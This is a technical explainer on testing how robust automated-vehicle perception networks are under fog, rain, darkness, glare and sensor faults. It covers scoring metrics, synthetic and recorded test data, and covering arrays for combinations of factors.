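# Testing the robustness of perception in automated vehicles across many environmental factors and their combinations

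## What a perception stack does and what a robustness test measures

An automated vehicle needs a description of the road around it before it can plan a path. The perception stack is the software that builds this description from raw sensor data, and most of it consists of neural networks. Robustness testing measures how well those networks perform in difficult conditions such as fog, rain, darkness, glare, dirt on a lens, or electronic noise in the sensor. These conditions can also occur together, and a network that performs well in fog and in darkness may still perform poorly on a foggy night.

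### From low sun to a braking decision

When a car drives towards a low sun, light strikes the camera at a shallow angle, scatters inside the lens and spreads a bright haze over part of the image, so a vehicle ahead loses contrast with the road. The sun can cause glare from outside the image, and angles just outside or near the field of view are often the most prone to it, according to *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025), which examines a fixed camera watching the area behind a reversing truck. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a US investigation of crashes involving Tesla's camera-only driver assistance, also covers glare.

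Most automated vehicles also carry lidar and radar. Lidar fires laser pulses and uses the timing or other properties of their echoes to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar works similarly with radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the faults of each of these outward-looking sensors. Lidar does not depend on daylight, but fog, rain and snow scatter its pulses, leaving fewer points and a shorter range. Radar works well in darkness and bad weather, but its waves can bounce off reflective surroundings and produce ghost objects. Lidar and radar can therefore compensate for the camera in low sun, but dense fog degrades both the camera and lidar, so the vehicle has to rely much more on radar.

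The sensor data then pass through several networks. An object detector draws a box around each vehicle or pedestrian and gives it a class and a confidence value. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, such as road, pavement or car. Other networks find lane markings and traffic lights. Tracking software links detections of the same object from frame to frame and uses them to estimate its speed. Fusion combines the results from different sensors. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the extended Kalman filter as a typical fusion method. The filter predicts where each object should be now and corrects the prediction with the new measurements.

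What comes out is a world model, usually a list of objects with positions, speeds and classes. The planning software predicts how those objects will move and chooses a trajectory, and the control software steers and brakes. (Some vehicles have an end-to-end network that goes straight from sensor data to steering and braking commands. It need not produce a list of objects along the way, so there may be nothing to test at that point.)

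Suppose the low sun makes the detector lose the car ahead for half a second. The tracker may still estimate the car's position by extrapolating, or the lidar may still detect the car and pass it to the fusion step. If neither happens, the planner receives an empty lane and will not brake for the car. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) sorts the possible errors in a world model into three kinds: an object is missing or invented, its state is wrong (for example, its speed is too low), or its class is wrong.

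A component is any part of the stack that engineers can test alone, such as the vehicle detector. Production stacks contain many components, and most published robustness tests evaluate individual components.

### The vocabulary of a test

The running example is a vehicle detector operating in fog, rain and low light. These three conditions are factors, meaning environmental or sensor variables that can disturb perception. Fog density varies continuously, so testers divide it into a few levels, here 0, 0.5 and 1. A configuration fixes a value for every factor, such as fog 0.5, rain 0 and low light 1. Three factors with three levels each give 27 configurations, and each additional factor multiplies that number by its number of levels.

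A scene is one recorded or simulated road situation with known correct labels. A case is one scene processed under one configuration. With 200 scenes, the full test in the example has 5,400 cases.

Dividing a continuous factor into levels loses information, and how much this matters depends on whether performance declines gradually or suddenly. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that four recent detectors got steadily worse as artificial corruptions became more severe. A few levels are probably enough to capture a decline like that. But if performance collapsed suddenly somewhere between fog 0.5 and fog 1, testing only at those two levels would not show where.

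The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work. It determines which configurations the system's perception must handle. In the widely used classification by the engineering society SAE, a Level 4 system does all the driving inside its domain, and only a Level 5 system has no such limit. If a robotaxi's domain excludes heavy fog, a detector that fails at fog 1 has not violated its requirements, but the vehicle must still detect that it has left its domain.

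The safety standard ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as dead pixels, while ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as lost contrast in fog. A robustness test can include both kinds of problem as factors. Deliberate attacks, such as a sticker designed to fool a detector, are a separate subject because the attacker chooses the disturbance to cause a failure.

### How to score a detector

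Scoring starts from ground truth, the correct answer for each scene. For a camera image, this is usually a set of boxes that people have drawn around the objects. The boxes are not perfect. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) points out that in KITTI, a well-known set of driving images, a box may mark where the annotator expected an object to be instead of what is visible, and that annotators treat partly hidden objects differently from image to image.

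The scoring software then compares each predicted box with the true boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right, they share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. This prediction counts as a match at the common threshold of 0.5 but as an error at 0.75.

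A predicted box that matches a true one is a true positive (TP). A predicted box without a partner is a false positive (FP), and a true box without a partner is a miss, or false negative (FN). Nobody counts true negatives, since an image contains endless places where there is correctly no box. Two ratios follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

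$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Suppose five scenes with fog at 0.5, rain at 0 and low light at 1 contain ten vehicles in total. The detector outputs eight boxes, and six of them match vehicles. That makes six true positives, two false positives and four misses. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and F1 is 12/18 = 0.67.

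Precision and recall depend on the confidence cut-off. Each box comes with a confidence value, and only boxes that meet the cut-off are counted. A lower cut-off finds more vehicles but also lets in more false boxes. Average precision avoids the need to choose a single cut-off by measuring the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off varies across its whole range. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this over all object classes. mAP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, and mAP50–95 averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

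*GLARE* (2022) reports that several traffic-sign detectors averaged only 19.4 out of 100 on this stricter scale when tested on real images with sun glare. Training on glare images raised the average to 39.6, and training on a mixture of conditions raised it to 42.3. The detectors are now old, but the size of the gain suggests that much of the problem was their training data, and that the glare had not simply hidden the signs.

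Segmentation tests apply IoU to regions of pixels, and a common tracking score also drops when the tracker swaps the identities of two objects. None of these standard measures accounts for how much an error matters for driving. Missing a car directly ahead lowers a detector's score as much as missing one in a distant side street. Hoss and colleagues cite an analysis of detectors on the nuScenes driving benchmark in which the ranking changed significantly when the metric included the effect on the planner.

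### From single cases to a robustness score

The robustness score summarises one configuration. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, define it for a network $M$ and $n$ labelled scenes as

$$r_\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[M(\pi_\sigma(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the configuration, $x_i$ is a scene, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $\pi_\sigma(x_i)$ is the scene after the disturbance. The bracket equals 1 if the network's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the score is the share of cases the network gets right.

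It is obvious what counts as right for a classifier, but testers have to define it for a detector, and the definition can greatly affect the score. If a case counts as right only when the detector finds every vehicle and adds no false box, the six errors in the example above could easily make all five scenes wrong and give a score of 0, while the F1 for the same output is 0.67. Testers often report F1 or mAP for each configuration instead of the share of cases the detector got right, which is fine as long as they say so.

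Aggregate robustness is the average of the scores over a stated set $\Theta$ of $N$ configurations:

$$R(\Theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\sigma \in \Theta} r_\sigma$$

This formula gives every configuration the same weight, although some are more common than others in real weather. To estimate performance on the road, a tester has to replace $1/N$ with weights $w_\sigma$ that reflect these frequencies.

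### When a disturbed scene keeps its label

One of the two ways to get test data for bad conditions is to record them. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from the BDD100K dataset and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night images from the ACDC dataset. The images are real, but the streets, cameras and vehicles change along with the weather, so a drop in the score combines the effects of all these changes.

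The other way is to add fog to a clear scene. Everything else stays the same, so any change in the output comes from the fog. The foggy scene also needs no new labels, because a car in light fog is still a car in the same place. Software testers call this a metamorphic test, which relies on a known relation between two inputs. Some disturbances, such as shifting or zooming the image, require the same change to the true bounding boxes.

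If the added fog is so dense that no one could find the car in the image, we learn nothing useful about a detector when it fails. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set the limit where people start to fail. They had about 2,000 participants recognise cars in images with eight kinds of disturbance, and measured the visible damage on a scale where 0 means none. For artificial frost the limit was 0.84, and up to that level a network's accuracy should be no lower than on the original images. A second requirement is only that the network give the same answer before and after the disturbance is added. Checking this needs no ground truth, and the limit for frost was 0.91. Both limits allow a lot of frost. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, failed on some images in which people had no trouble recognising the car.

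Human checks are slow, and automatic ones could save time. Arif and colleagues tried a statistical measure of how far disturbed images lie from clean ones. It helped filter out images that were too badly degraded, but some images were recognisable while others with the same score were not. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) relies on human judgement and counts a transformed image as valid if people give it the same label as the original.

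Real recordings run into the same limit. *ACDC* (2021) reports image regions whose content nobody could make out. Its annotators labelled these regions with the help of clear-weather pictures of the same place and the original video, and a mask records which pixels needed that help. This is sensible because a hidden car is still on the road. Such a case is an unfair test of a camera detector, but a good test of whether the vehicle detects that its camera has become useless. It may also be a fair test of the radar, since the human standard only makes sense for a sensor that works roughly like an eye.

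### Three different questions

A table of robustness scores can show three separate things: how well the perception stack performs on average, whether it passes under every relevant combination of environmental factors, and how it performs in the worst case.

Suppose the detector in the running example has to reach a score of 0.80. It scores 0.93 in 26 of the 27 configurations and 0.12 in the last one, where fog, rain and low light are all at 1. The aggregate robustness is exactly 0.90, which is above the requirement. If that last configuration makes up one in a thousand real drives, the weighted average rounds to 0.93, the same score as in the other 26 configurations, so the result doesn't show the failure.

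To estimate the average, a tester needs a realistic distribution of conditions and enough random cases drawn from it. To check every combination, the tester needs a pass mark for each configuration and a test plan that includes all of them, however rare. The worst case is harder to find because it may not be among the listed configurations. A mixture such as fog 0.7 with rain 0.9 could be worse than anything at the chosen levels, and finding it requires a search. Even a successful search shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as the one it found. Arif and colleagues state that aggregate robustness is an empirical summary, not a guarantee, and they leave worst-case guarantees to formal verification of selected parts of the test space.

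Mahin and colleagues found that the detector YOLO11m kept about 75% of its clear-weather mAP50 on average across fog, rain, snow and night, but only 46% at night. Fog did not lower the score at all. For trucks at night, mAP50 fell from 0.634 to 0.057, a loss of 91%. The study reports no separate result for a rainy or foggy night, so its results don't show whether every combination passes.

The 91% may also be unreliable, because the night images contain only 22 trucks. The reported recall of 0.2273 corresponds to finding five of them, and finding one more would have raised recall by about 4.5 percentage points. The lowest of many scores tends to be low partly by chance, so the worst result in a table most needs to be repeated on new scenes.

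## Choosing the factors and producing the disturbed test data

A robustness test can only reveal problems with the factors it includes. A detector that passes in fog, rain and low light may still fail when the lens is scratched, and its test scores will not show this. Testers choose the factors from the operational design domain, an analysis of how the sensors can fail, and faults that engineers already know about. They then need sensor data in which these factors vary, and every method of obtaining such data is inaccurate in some way.

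### Where the factors come from

The operational design domain determines which weather and lighting factors to test and over what range. If a robotaxi has to drive by day and by night, in rain of up to 20 mm per hour and in fog with at least 100 m of visibility, the factors include darkness, rain rate and visibility.

The condition of the sensors needs a separate hazard analysis. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) applied failure mode and effects analysis, a standard reliability method, to a vehicle camera. They divided the camera into lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor, listed the ways each part can fail, and traced how each failure affects the image. They identified 26 failure modes, including condensation, sand and a processor that stops removing noise. The method normally also ranks failures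 by probability and severity, but they had no data for credible ratings, so they instead measured how much the failures degraded the performance of object detectors.

Only 15 of the 26 failures went into that experiment. Some failures were left out because they produce no image for a detector to process. Others look the same in the picture. Dust on the image sensor and dirt on the lens both leave dark spots, for example, so one factor can stand for both. Ceccarelli and Secci made 130 variants of the remaining failures and ran six detectors on altered KITTI images. Even 500 dead pixels lowered average precision by only about four percentage points in the worst case. But when the processor failed to correct colour fringes at the edges of objects, even the mildest variant lowered the average precision of the detector FastBox from 87% to 23%. The detectors are old now, but an engineer choosing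 factors by intuition would probably have ranked dead pixels well above colour fringes.

A long list of disturbances takes a lot of time to work through, but it can be shortened by dropping those that overlap with others. Hsiang and Chen (2024), in *Development of an Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification*, measured this overlap for pairs of disturbances. They trained one model on disturbance A and another on disturbance B, then checked what share of the B model's improvement on B the A model also achieved, and vice versa. The overlap is the average of the two shares, so 60% and 20% give 0.4. With a limit of 0.4, they cut nine disturbances to fog, 2 × 2 clusters of broken pixels, and raindrops on the windscreen. Training on these three took under 5 hours instead of 73, and the resulting city model did slightly better across all nine disturbances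 than the model trained on all nine (75.8 against 75.1).

That works well for saving training time but is riskier for choosing tests. Falling rain was dropped from the list, probably because their simulator shows rain largely as reduced visibility, which makes it look like fog. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for networks that count people in crowds, also found disturbances with similar effects on the scores but kept them all, because similar scores can have different causes that need different fixes.

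### The 108 rows of the York grid

Engineers can also start from lists of known faults. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, began with thirty camera "noise factors" that earlier work had collected from practical experience and experts. Their position paper, led from the University of York, does not test any detector, and its expert judgements are illustrations.

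The factors fall into five groups: manufacturing variation between cameras, change over time, usage, environment, and interaction with other systems such as the windscreen or the power supply. A factor stays on the list only if it changes the brightness or position of pixels, which excludes factors that only slow the frame rate or drop frames. This makes sense for a detector that processes single images, but a tracker needs regular frames, so a list for the whole perception stack should include these factors.

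The usage group has six factors. Four have two states each: sensor misplacement, vehicle impact, contaminants, and the vehicle's dynamic settings. Obstructions and lens scratches have three, namely normal, low and high. Multiplying gives 2⁴ × 3² = 144 combinations, but the published grid has 108 rows. That is exactly what remains after removing every combination with an impact and no misplaced sensor:

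$$3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 108$$

The leading 3 counts the surviving combinations of misplacement and impact, and the other numbers are the states of the remaining four factors.

The factor table lists two more dependencies in this group. Scratches go with obstructions, and changed dynamic settings go with misplacement. The grid enforces neither, since its second row changes only the dynamic settings and its third has only a light scratch. Enforcing both would leave 70 rows. Not enforcing them seems right, since a lens can get scratched without anything blocking it. The one rule the grid does apply is similarly doubtful, because a car can be bumped without its camera moving.

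Each row then becomes part of a safety requirement. In the paper's example, when the vehicle is 50 m from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions under the conditions of row 1, which has no degradation. Replacing row 1 with row 3 gives a requirement for the same performance with a lightly scratched lens. An engineer can then trace any failed test to one requirement and one row, and can see which rows have no test yet.

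Shahbeigi and colleagues describe a "low" scratch as one that the network tolerates and a "high" scratch as one that impairs object detection. If the tester sets the levels this way, the detector will by definition pass the low rows and have trouble in the high rows. Setting them by scratch width in millimetres, or by the share of the lens that scratches cover, would avoid this problem.

The grid also combines factors only within a group. The five groups have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows, or 252 in total. This restriction is understandable, since combining factors across groups would give 80.6 million rows. But it means that no row combines low illumination, which is in the environment group, with lens scratches, which are in the usage group.

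### Impossible and merely unlikely combinations

A tester should remove a combination only if it cannot happen. Unlikely combinations can stay, with a small weight in the average. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) allows only one kind of falling precipitation per scene in its edited KITTI images. With five factors, this removes one of the ten possible pairs and three of the ten triples. Rain may still fall on snow that is already on the ground. The rule is simple and mostly right, but it also removes sleet, in which rain and snow fall together.

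Whether a disturbance is realistic can depend on the scene. *Test-Time Training for Robust Text-Guided Open-Vocabulary Object Counting* (2026) describes a set of disturbed images in which rain and fog appear only outdoors. A language model sorted the scenes into indoor and outdoor, and people checked the result. A driving test needs the same kind of check for tunnels and covered car parks.

### What gets lost between levels

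Hsiang and Chen ran a detector in simulated city scenes at seven levels of fog. The detector's average precision (AP50) fell from 78.3 in clear air to 75.5 at 200 m of visibility, 64.3 at 110 m, 43.7 at 50 m and 6.9 at 20 m.

Suppose they had tested only at 200, 110 and 20 m of visibility, and the detector had to reach 50. A straight line between the results at 110 and 20 m would put the minimum visibility at about 88 m, while the full set of measurements puts it at about 64 m. The coarse test would have kept vehicles off the road in fog that the detector can handle. If the curve had bent the other way, the straight-line estimate would have let vehicles drive in fog too dense for the detector.

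Their raindrop test has a bigger gap, because it has no measurements between rain rates of 0 and 20 mm/h, the range that covers almost all ordinary rain. With simulated drops on the windscreen, AP50 was 66.9 at 20 mm/h and 61.1 at 50 mm/h. Two thirds of the total loss had already happened at 20 mm/h, the lowest rate they tested.

Levels also need a physical unit. *RESBev* (2026), which tests networks that build a bird's-eye view from six cameras, sets its three fog levels at 0.3, 1.2 and 1.5 without giving a unit. Its three darkness levels multiply the image brightness by 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3, so the image darkens sharply from level 1 to level 2 but barely changes from level 2 to level 3. Ceccarelli and Secci simulated rain by laying one of five pictures of raindrops over the image. One detector's average precision ranged from 21% to 87% depending on the picture, and none of the five is tied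 to a rain rate.

Such numbers are enough to compare two detectors on the same images, but not to check a detector against its operational design domain, which is specified in metres and millimetres per hour. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting people from the air, partly addresses this because its levels increase with stated physical quantities, but the levels were not fitted to field measurements.

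### Fog from an equation

Editing existing images is the cheapest way to produce disturbed data. The standard fog model mixes the light from an object with light that the fog itself scatters into the camera:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $J$ is the brightness of a pixel in the clear image, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, $d$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ is the fog density. The transmittance $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. Because $t$ depends on $d$, the software needs a distance for every pixel, which another neural network usually estimates.

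Li and colleagues use $t = e^{-0.06sd}$, where $s$ is a fog setting from 0 to 1 and $d$ is the distance in metres. Meteorologists commonly define visibility in fog as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about $3/\beta$. Here $\beta = 0.06s$, so visibility in their images is about $50/s$ metres.

| Fog setting | Visibility | Light kept from 20 m | From 50 m | From 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
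| 0.25 | 200 m | 74% | 47% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 100 m | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 | 50 m | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |

For example, suppose a dark car 50 m away has a brightness of 0.2, the road has a brightness of 0.4, and the fog has a brightness of 0.8. At fog 0.5, the car's brightness becomes 0.2 × 0.223 + 0.8 × 0.777 = 0.67 and the road's becomes 0.71. The difference between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.045, which leaves the detector less contrast for finding the car.

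The equation may also explain why the detector's score in Hsiang and Chen's fog tests drops so sharply between 50 m and 20 m of visibility. If their simulator defines visibility in the same way, that step raises the fog density from 0.06 to 0.15, while the step from 200 m to 170 m raises it by less than 0.003. Per unit of density, the score fell a little more slowly in the thickest fog. Levels of 50, 33, 25 and 20 m would have divided the large step evenly, so it is best to space the levels by density and report them in metres.

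The model still makes the fog equally dense everywhere, whereas real fog is patchy. It also ignores the glow around headlights, and its accuracy depends on the distance estimates. If the network estimates that the car is 60 m away when it is 50 m away, the edited image keeps 17% of the car's light instead of 22%.

Many tests leave out distance. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) simulates fog by laying a cloudy pattern over the whole image with an opacity between 0.4 and 0.8. At 0.6, a car directly ahead loses as much contrast as one at the end of the street. Real fog would obscure the distant car more, so the pattern is not a realistic simulation of fog, though it may be a reasonable one of a dirty or misted windscreen. The same benchmark places sun glare at a random point in the image, which can be in the middle of the road.

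### Simulators and generated images

In a simulator, the tester controls everything and gets the correct labels automatically. Hsiang and Chen recorded traffic scenes in the commercial simulator VTD and replayed them with identical vehicle movements, so only the weather and sensor noise changed.

The VTD simulator sets rain by a density between 0 and 1, not in mm/h, and raising the density adds streaks to the image but does not make distant objects fade. Hsiang and Chen therefore used a published formula to convert rain rate into visibility and set both together, pairing rain rates of 43 to 48 mm/h with visibility of roughly 300 to 200 m.

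The simulator had no drops on the windscreen either, so they built a separate tool. It calculates how much water falls at a given rain rate, divides by the volume of a typical drop, and scales the result to the patch of glass in front of the camera. At 20 mm/h, a typical drop is 1.83 mm across and holds about 3.2 microlitres, so a 10 × 10 cm patch gets about 17 drops per second, or roughly one every two frames at 30 frames per second. The tool also lets drops merge and run down the glass. But the formula leaves out the car's speed, and a car on a motorway runs into far more drops than a parked one.

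Generative networks offer a third way to change the weather. CycleGAN, from 2017, learns to turn one kind of image into another, such as clear streets into foggy ones, without needing matching pairs. The results can look much more natural than an overlay, but the tester can't set the visibility in metres, because the network only learns what fog tends to look like. It may also turn a distant pedestrian into part of a hedge. The original label would then be wrong, and the test would count a missed detection for a person who is no longer in the image. Generated test images therefore need the validity checks described in the previous section more than any other kind.

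### Rain on a test track

A few facilities can make real rain on demand, including the Virginia Smart Roads test track, where towers 10 m apart spray water over more than 200 m of road. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, recorded the SensorRainFall dataset there. A car with cameras, radar and lidar drove towards a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian. The dataset has 1,231 front-camera images taken at known distances from 4 to 250 m, in four conditions: clear daylight, rainy daylight, rainy night, and rainy night under streetlights.

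The water, the drops on the glass and the reflections on the road are all real. The targets and the track stay the same, so the comparison is much cleaner than one between different datasets. It is also very narrow, with one car, one dummy and one stretch of road. The dummy wore a plastic poncho to keep it dry, and pilot tests showed that the poncho made it easier to see, so Jiang and colleagues sensibly kept it on in dry weather too. The dataset has no recordings from clear nights, so nobody can tell how much of the loss on a rainy night comes from the rain. The rain rate is also inconsistent, at 64 mm/h in the main text but 20 and 40 mm/h in the supplement, which is a problem because controlled rain is the dataset's main selling point.

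To score the detectors, Jiang and colleagues defined the Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD), the farthest distance at which a detector is still reliable. For every image they multiply the IoU of the detector's best box by its confidence. This gives a quality value $Y$ between 0 and 1. They fit a smooth curve through these values to get the mean at each distance $x$, then look for distances at which the scatter around the curve changes, and estimate a separate standard deviation for each stretch in between. Assuming a normal distribution, they compute

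$$\text{PCD} = \max\{x : P(Y_x > y_{\min}) > p_{\min}\}$$

Suppose the mean quality at 60 m is 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the tester wants at least 0.5. The probability of reaching it is 79%. That is enough if $p_{\min}$ is 0.5, but not if it is 0.9. A steadier detector with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.05 reaches 95% and passes both. Average precision gives no credit for that steadiness. The average PCD covers many choices of the two thresholds, and for the red car it came out as follows, in metres:

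| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

The best detector on a clear day is the worst on a rainy night, and vice versa. Under streetlights, four of the five detectors got better at detecting the car, but all five got worse at detecting the pedestrian. The data from one lit stretch of road aren't enough to explain why.

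A distance in metres is easy to use, because an engineer can compare it directly with a braking distance. However, the definition takes the largest distance that passes, so a detector that fails at 40 m and recovers at 60 m gets a PCD of 60 m. The definition also relies on the detector's own confidence, and detectors differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Mahin and colleagues found that the average gap between confidence and the share of correct boxes was below 0.03 for their YOLO detectors and above 0.4 for DETR, an early transformer-based detector. A detector that finds the car but always gives it a low confidence will get a short PCD, even though lowering its confidence cut-off might be enough to fix this.

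### Recorded weather

Recordings from ordinary roads have the most realistic weather, but researchers have the least control over it. In a study using such recordings, Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on 490 ACDC images in fog, 1,661 in rain, 496 in snow and 487 at night. Across the detectors, mAP50 fell by 50 to 63% at night, 19 to 35% in rain, 16 to 24% in snow and 0 to 3% in fog.

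The scores for individual classes cast doubt on the good overall result in fog. For trucks, the detector Faster R-CNN scored 0.48 in clear weather and 0.61 in fog. The fog images contain 401 trucks, so a small sample does not explain the difference. Fog does not make trucks easier to see, so the trucks in ACDC must be easier to detect than those in BDD100K for some other reason, perhaps because they are closer or less often hidden. The published loss for this case is zero because the formula replaces every improvement with zero, which hides the best evidence that the two datasets are not comparable.

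The same problem affects every other number in the study by an unknown amount. Scoring the detectors on labelled versions of ACDC's own clear-weather pictures would give a much better baseline. The large drop at night is probably real, because it appears in all five detectors and is far bigger than the other drops.

Mahin and colleagues also rank the detectors by the share of their clear-weather score that they keep. Faster R-CNN ranks first with 80%, ahead of YOLO11m with 75%, but it averages only 0.45 in bad weather, compared with 0.51 for YOLO11m. A detector can look robust on this measure because its clear-weather score is low. The recordings have labels such as "rain" instead of a rate in mm/h, so no one can place the results on a physical scale.

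### Does artificial fog predict real fog?

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tests whether artificial disturbances are a good substitute for real bad weather. It uses segmentation networks that were all trained on the same clear street images from the Cityscapes dataset. Each network processed Cityscapes images with 15 artificial disturbances at medium strength, and then the real bad-weather images of ACDC. If artificial disturbances are a good substitute, networks that do well on one set should do well on the other.

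The average scores had a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For single conditions it was 0.87 for snow, 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between the artificial brightness change and real night. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that artificial disturbances are a reliable proxy. That seems too generous, because better networks tend to be better at everything, so some correlation would appear even if the disturbances had nothing to do with weather. The correlation should therefore be compared with how well plain accuracy on clean images predicts the ACDC scores. A correlation between networks also doesn't measure the size of the loss. If every network lost 10 points in artificial fog and 30 in real fog, the correlation would still be perfect.

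The two weakest results are fairly easy to explain. The brightness disturbance in this widely used set makes images lighter, so it does not resemble night. The fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, as *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (2023) describes. This algorithm draws a random cloud texture and ignores distance, so the 0.35 applies only to fog of that kind, and the fog equation above may or may not do better. Surprisingly, artificial frost predicted performance in real fog far better (0.68) than artificial fog did, so how closely a disturbance looks like real weather is apparently a poor guide to whether it causes the same errors.

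The study's 15 disturbances did not include artificial rain. CrowdCC tuned its rain and snow more carefully than most benchmarks do, adjusting them until selected image statistics fell within the middle 80% of the range in real photographs. But it did not check whether the ranking of networks carries over to real weather, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Older evidence supports the use of artificial blur. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that every method that helped image classifiers against artificial disturbances also helped on 1,000 real blurry photographs, but blur is much easier to imitate than weather.

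Hsiang and Chen tested their simulator-trained detectors on DAWN, a set of real bad-weather photographs. Adding simulated disturbances to the training of their city model raised the score only from 44.2 to 45.8. Adding clear daytime photographs of realistic streets instead helped considerably more, raising the score to 52.8, and using both brought it to 56.6.

SensorRainFall would allow a more direct test because its clear and rainy daylight images show the same car on the same track at known distances. Researchers could add artificial rain to the clear images and check whether a detector loses the car at the same distance as in the real rain. They would first have to find out how hard it was raining in the rainy images.

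### When several effects share an image

With more than one disturbance, the order of the edits can matter. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) gives the example of blurring an image and shrinking it, where shrinking stands for moving the object farther away. Blurring after shrinking imitates a camera out of focus, while blurring first imitates a blurry object that is then moved away.

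Fog and darkness show how large the effect can be. Take the car and road from the fog example, at 0.67 and 0.71, and darken the foggy image to 30% of its brightness. They end up at 0.20 and 0.21. Now darken the clear image first and add the same daytime fog afterwards. The car and road come out at 0.64 and 0.65, a bright white haze in the middle of the night. If the tester dims the fog to 30% as well, the two orders agree exactly. (Neither of them includes headlights shining into the fog, which is what a driver would actually notice.)

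The order matters more for sensor noise. In the correctly darkened foggy image, the car and the road differ by only 0.013. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to this image largely hides the car's outline because the noise is larger than the difference. If the tester adds the same noise to the clear image first, the fog and the darkening reduce its standard deviation to about 0.001, and the outline remains visible. This makes the test much easier, even though the noise setting is the same.

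It makes sense to apply the disturbances in the order in which the light travels, starting with the scene and its lighting, then the air, the windscreen and lens, the image sensor, and finally the processor. For weather, Li and colleagues follow this order by editing snow and wetness on the ground first, then the lighting, then the fog, and adding the falling rain or snow last.

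## Covering combinations of factors with few tests

A test with $k$ factors at $v$ levels each has $v^k$ possible configurations. Three factors at three levels make 27 configurations, but twelve factors at five levels make 5¹² = 244,140,625. Testing 200 scenes in each of these would produce about 49 billion cases, which would take a detector more than 15 years to process at 100 images per second.

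Software engineers have the same problem with programs that have many settings. They usually use combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of values for any two or three factors rather than for all factors together. This takes surprisingly few tests. Whether it finds the important failures depends on how many factors must combine to cause them.

### Nine tests instead of 81

A t-way combination fixes the values of $t$ factors and leaves the others open. "Fog 1 and low light 0.5" is a 2-way combination, or pair. The number of t-way combinations is

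$$\binom{k}{t}\,v^t$$

where the first term counts the ways to choose $t$ of the $k$ factors. Twelve factors at five levels have 66 × 25 = 1,650 pairs, and every configuration contains 66 of them at once. T-way coverage is the share of all possible t-way combinations that appear in at least one test. A covering array is a set of tests that brings this share to 100%.

A small one is easy to build by hand. The running example has fog, rain and low light, and we can add dirt on the lens as a fourth factor, also with levels 0, 0.5 and 1. The nine rows list every pair of fog and rain levels. Low light is 0, 0.5, 1 in the rows without fog, and for each higher fog level the first value moves to the end. Dirt starts as 0, 1, 0.5, and for each higher fog level the last value moves to the front.

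| Test | Fog | Rain | Low light | Dirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Any two columns now contain all nine pairs of levels, so nine of the 81 configurations cover every pair.

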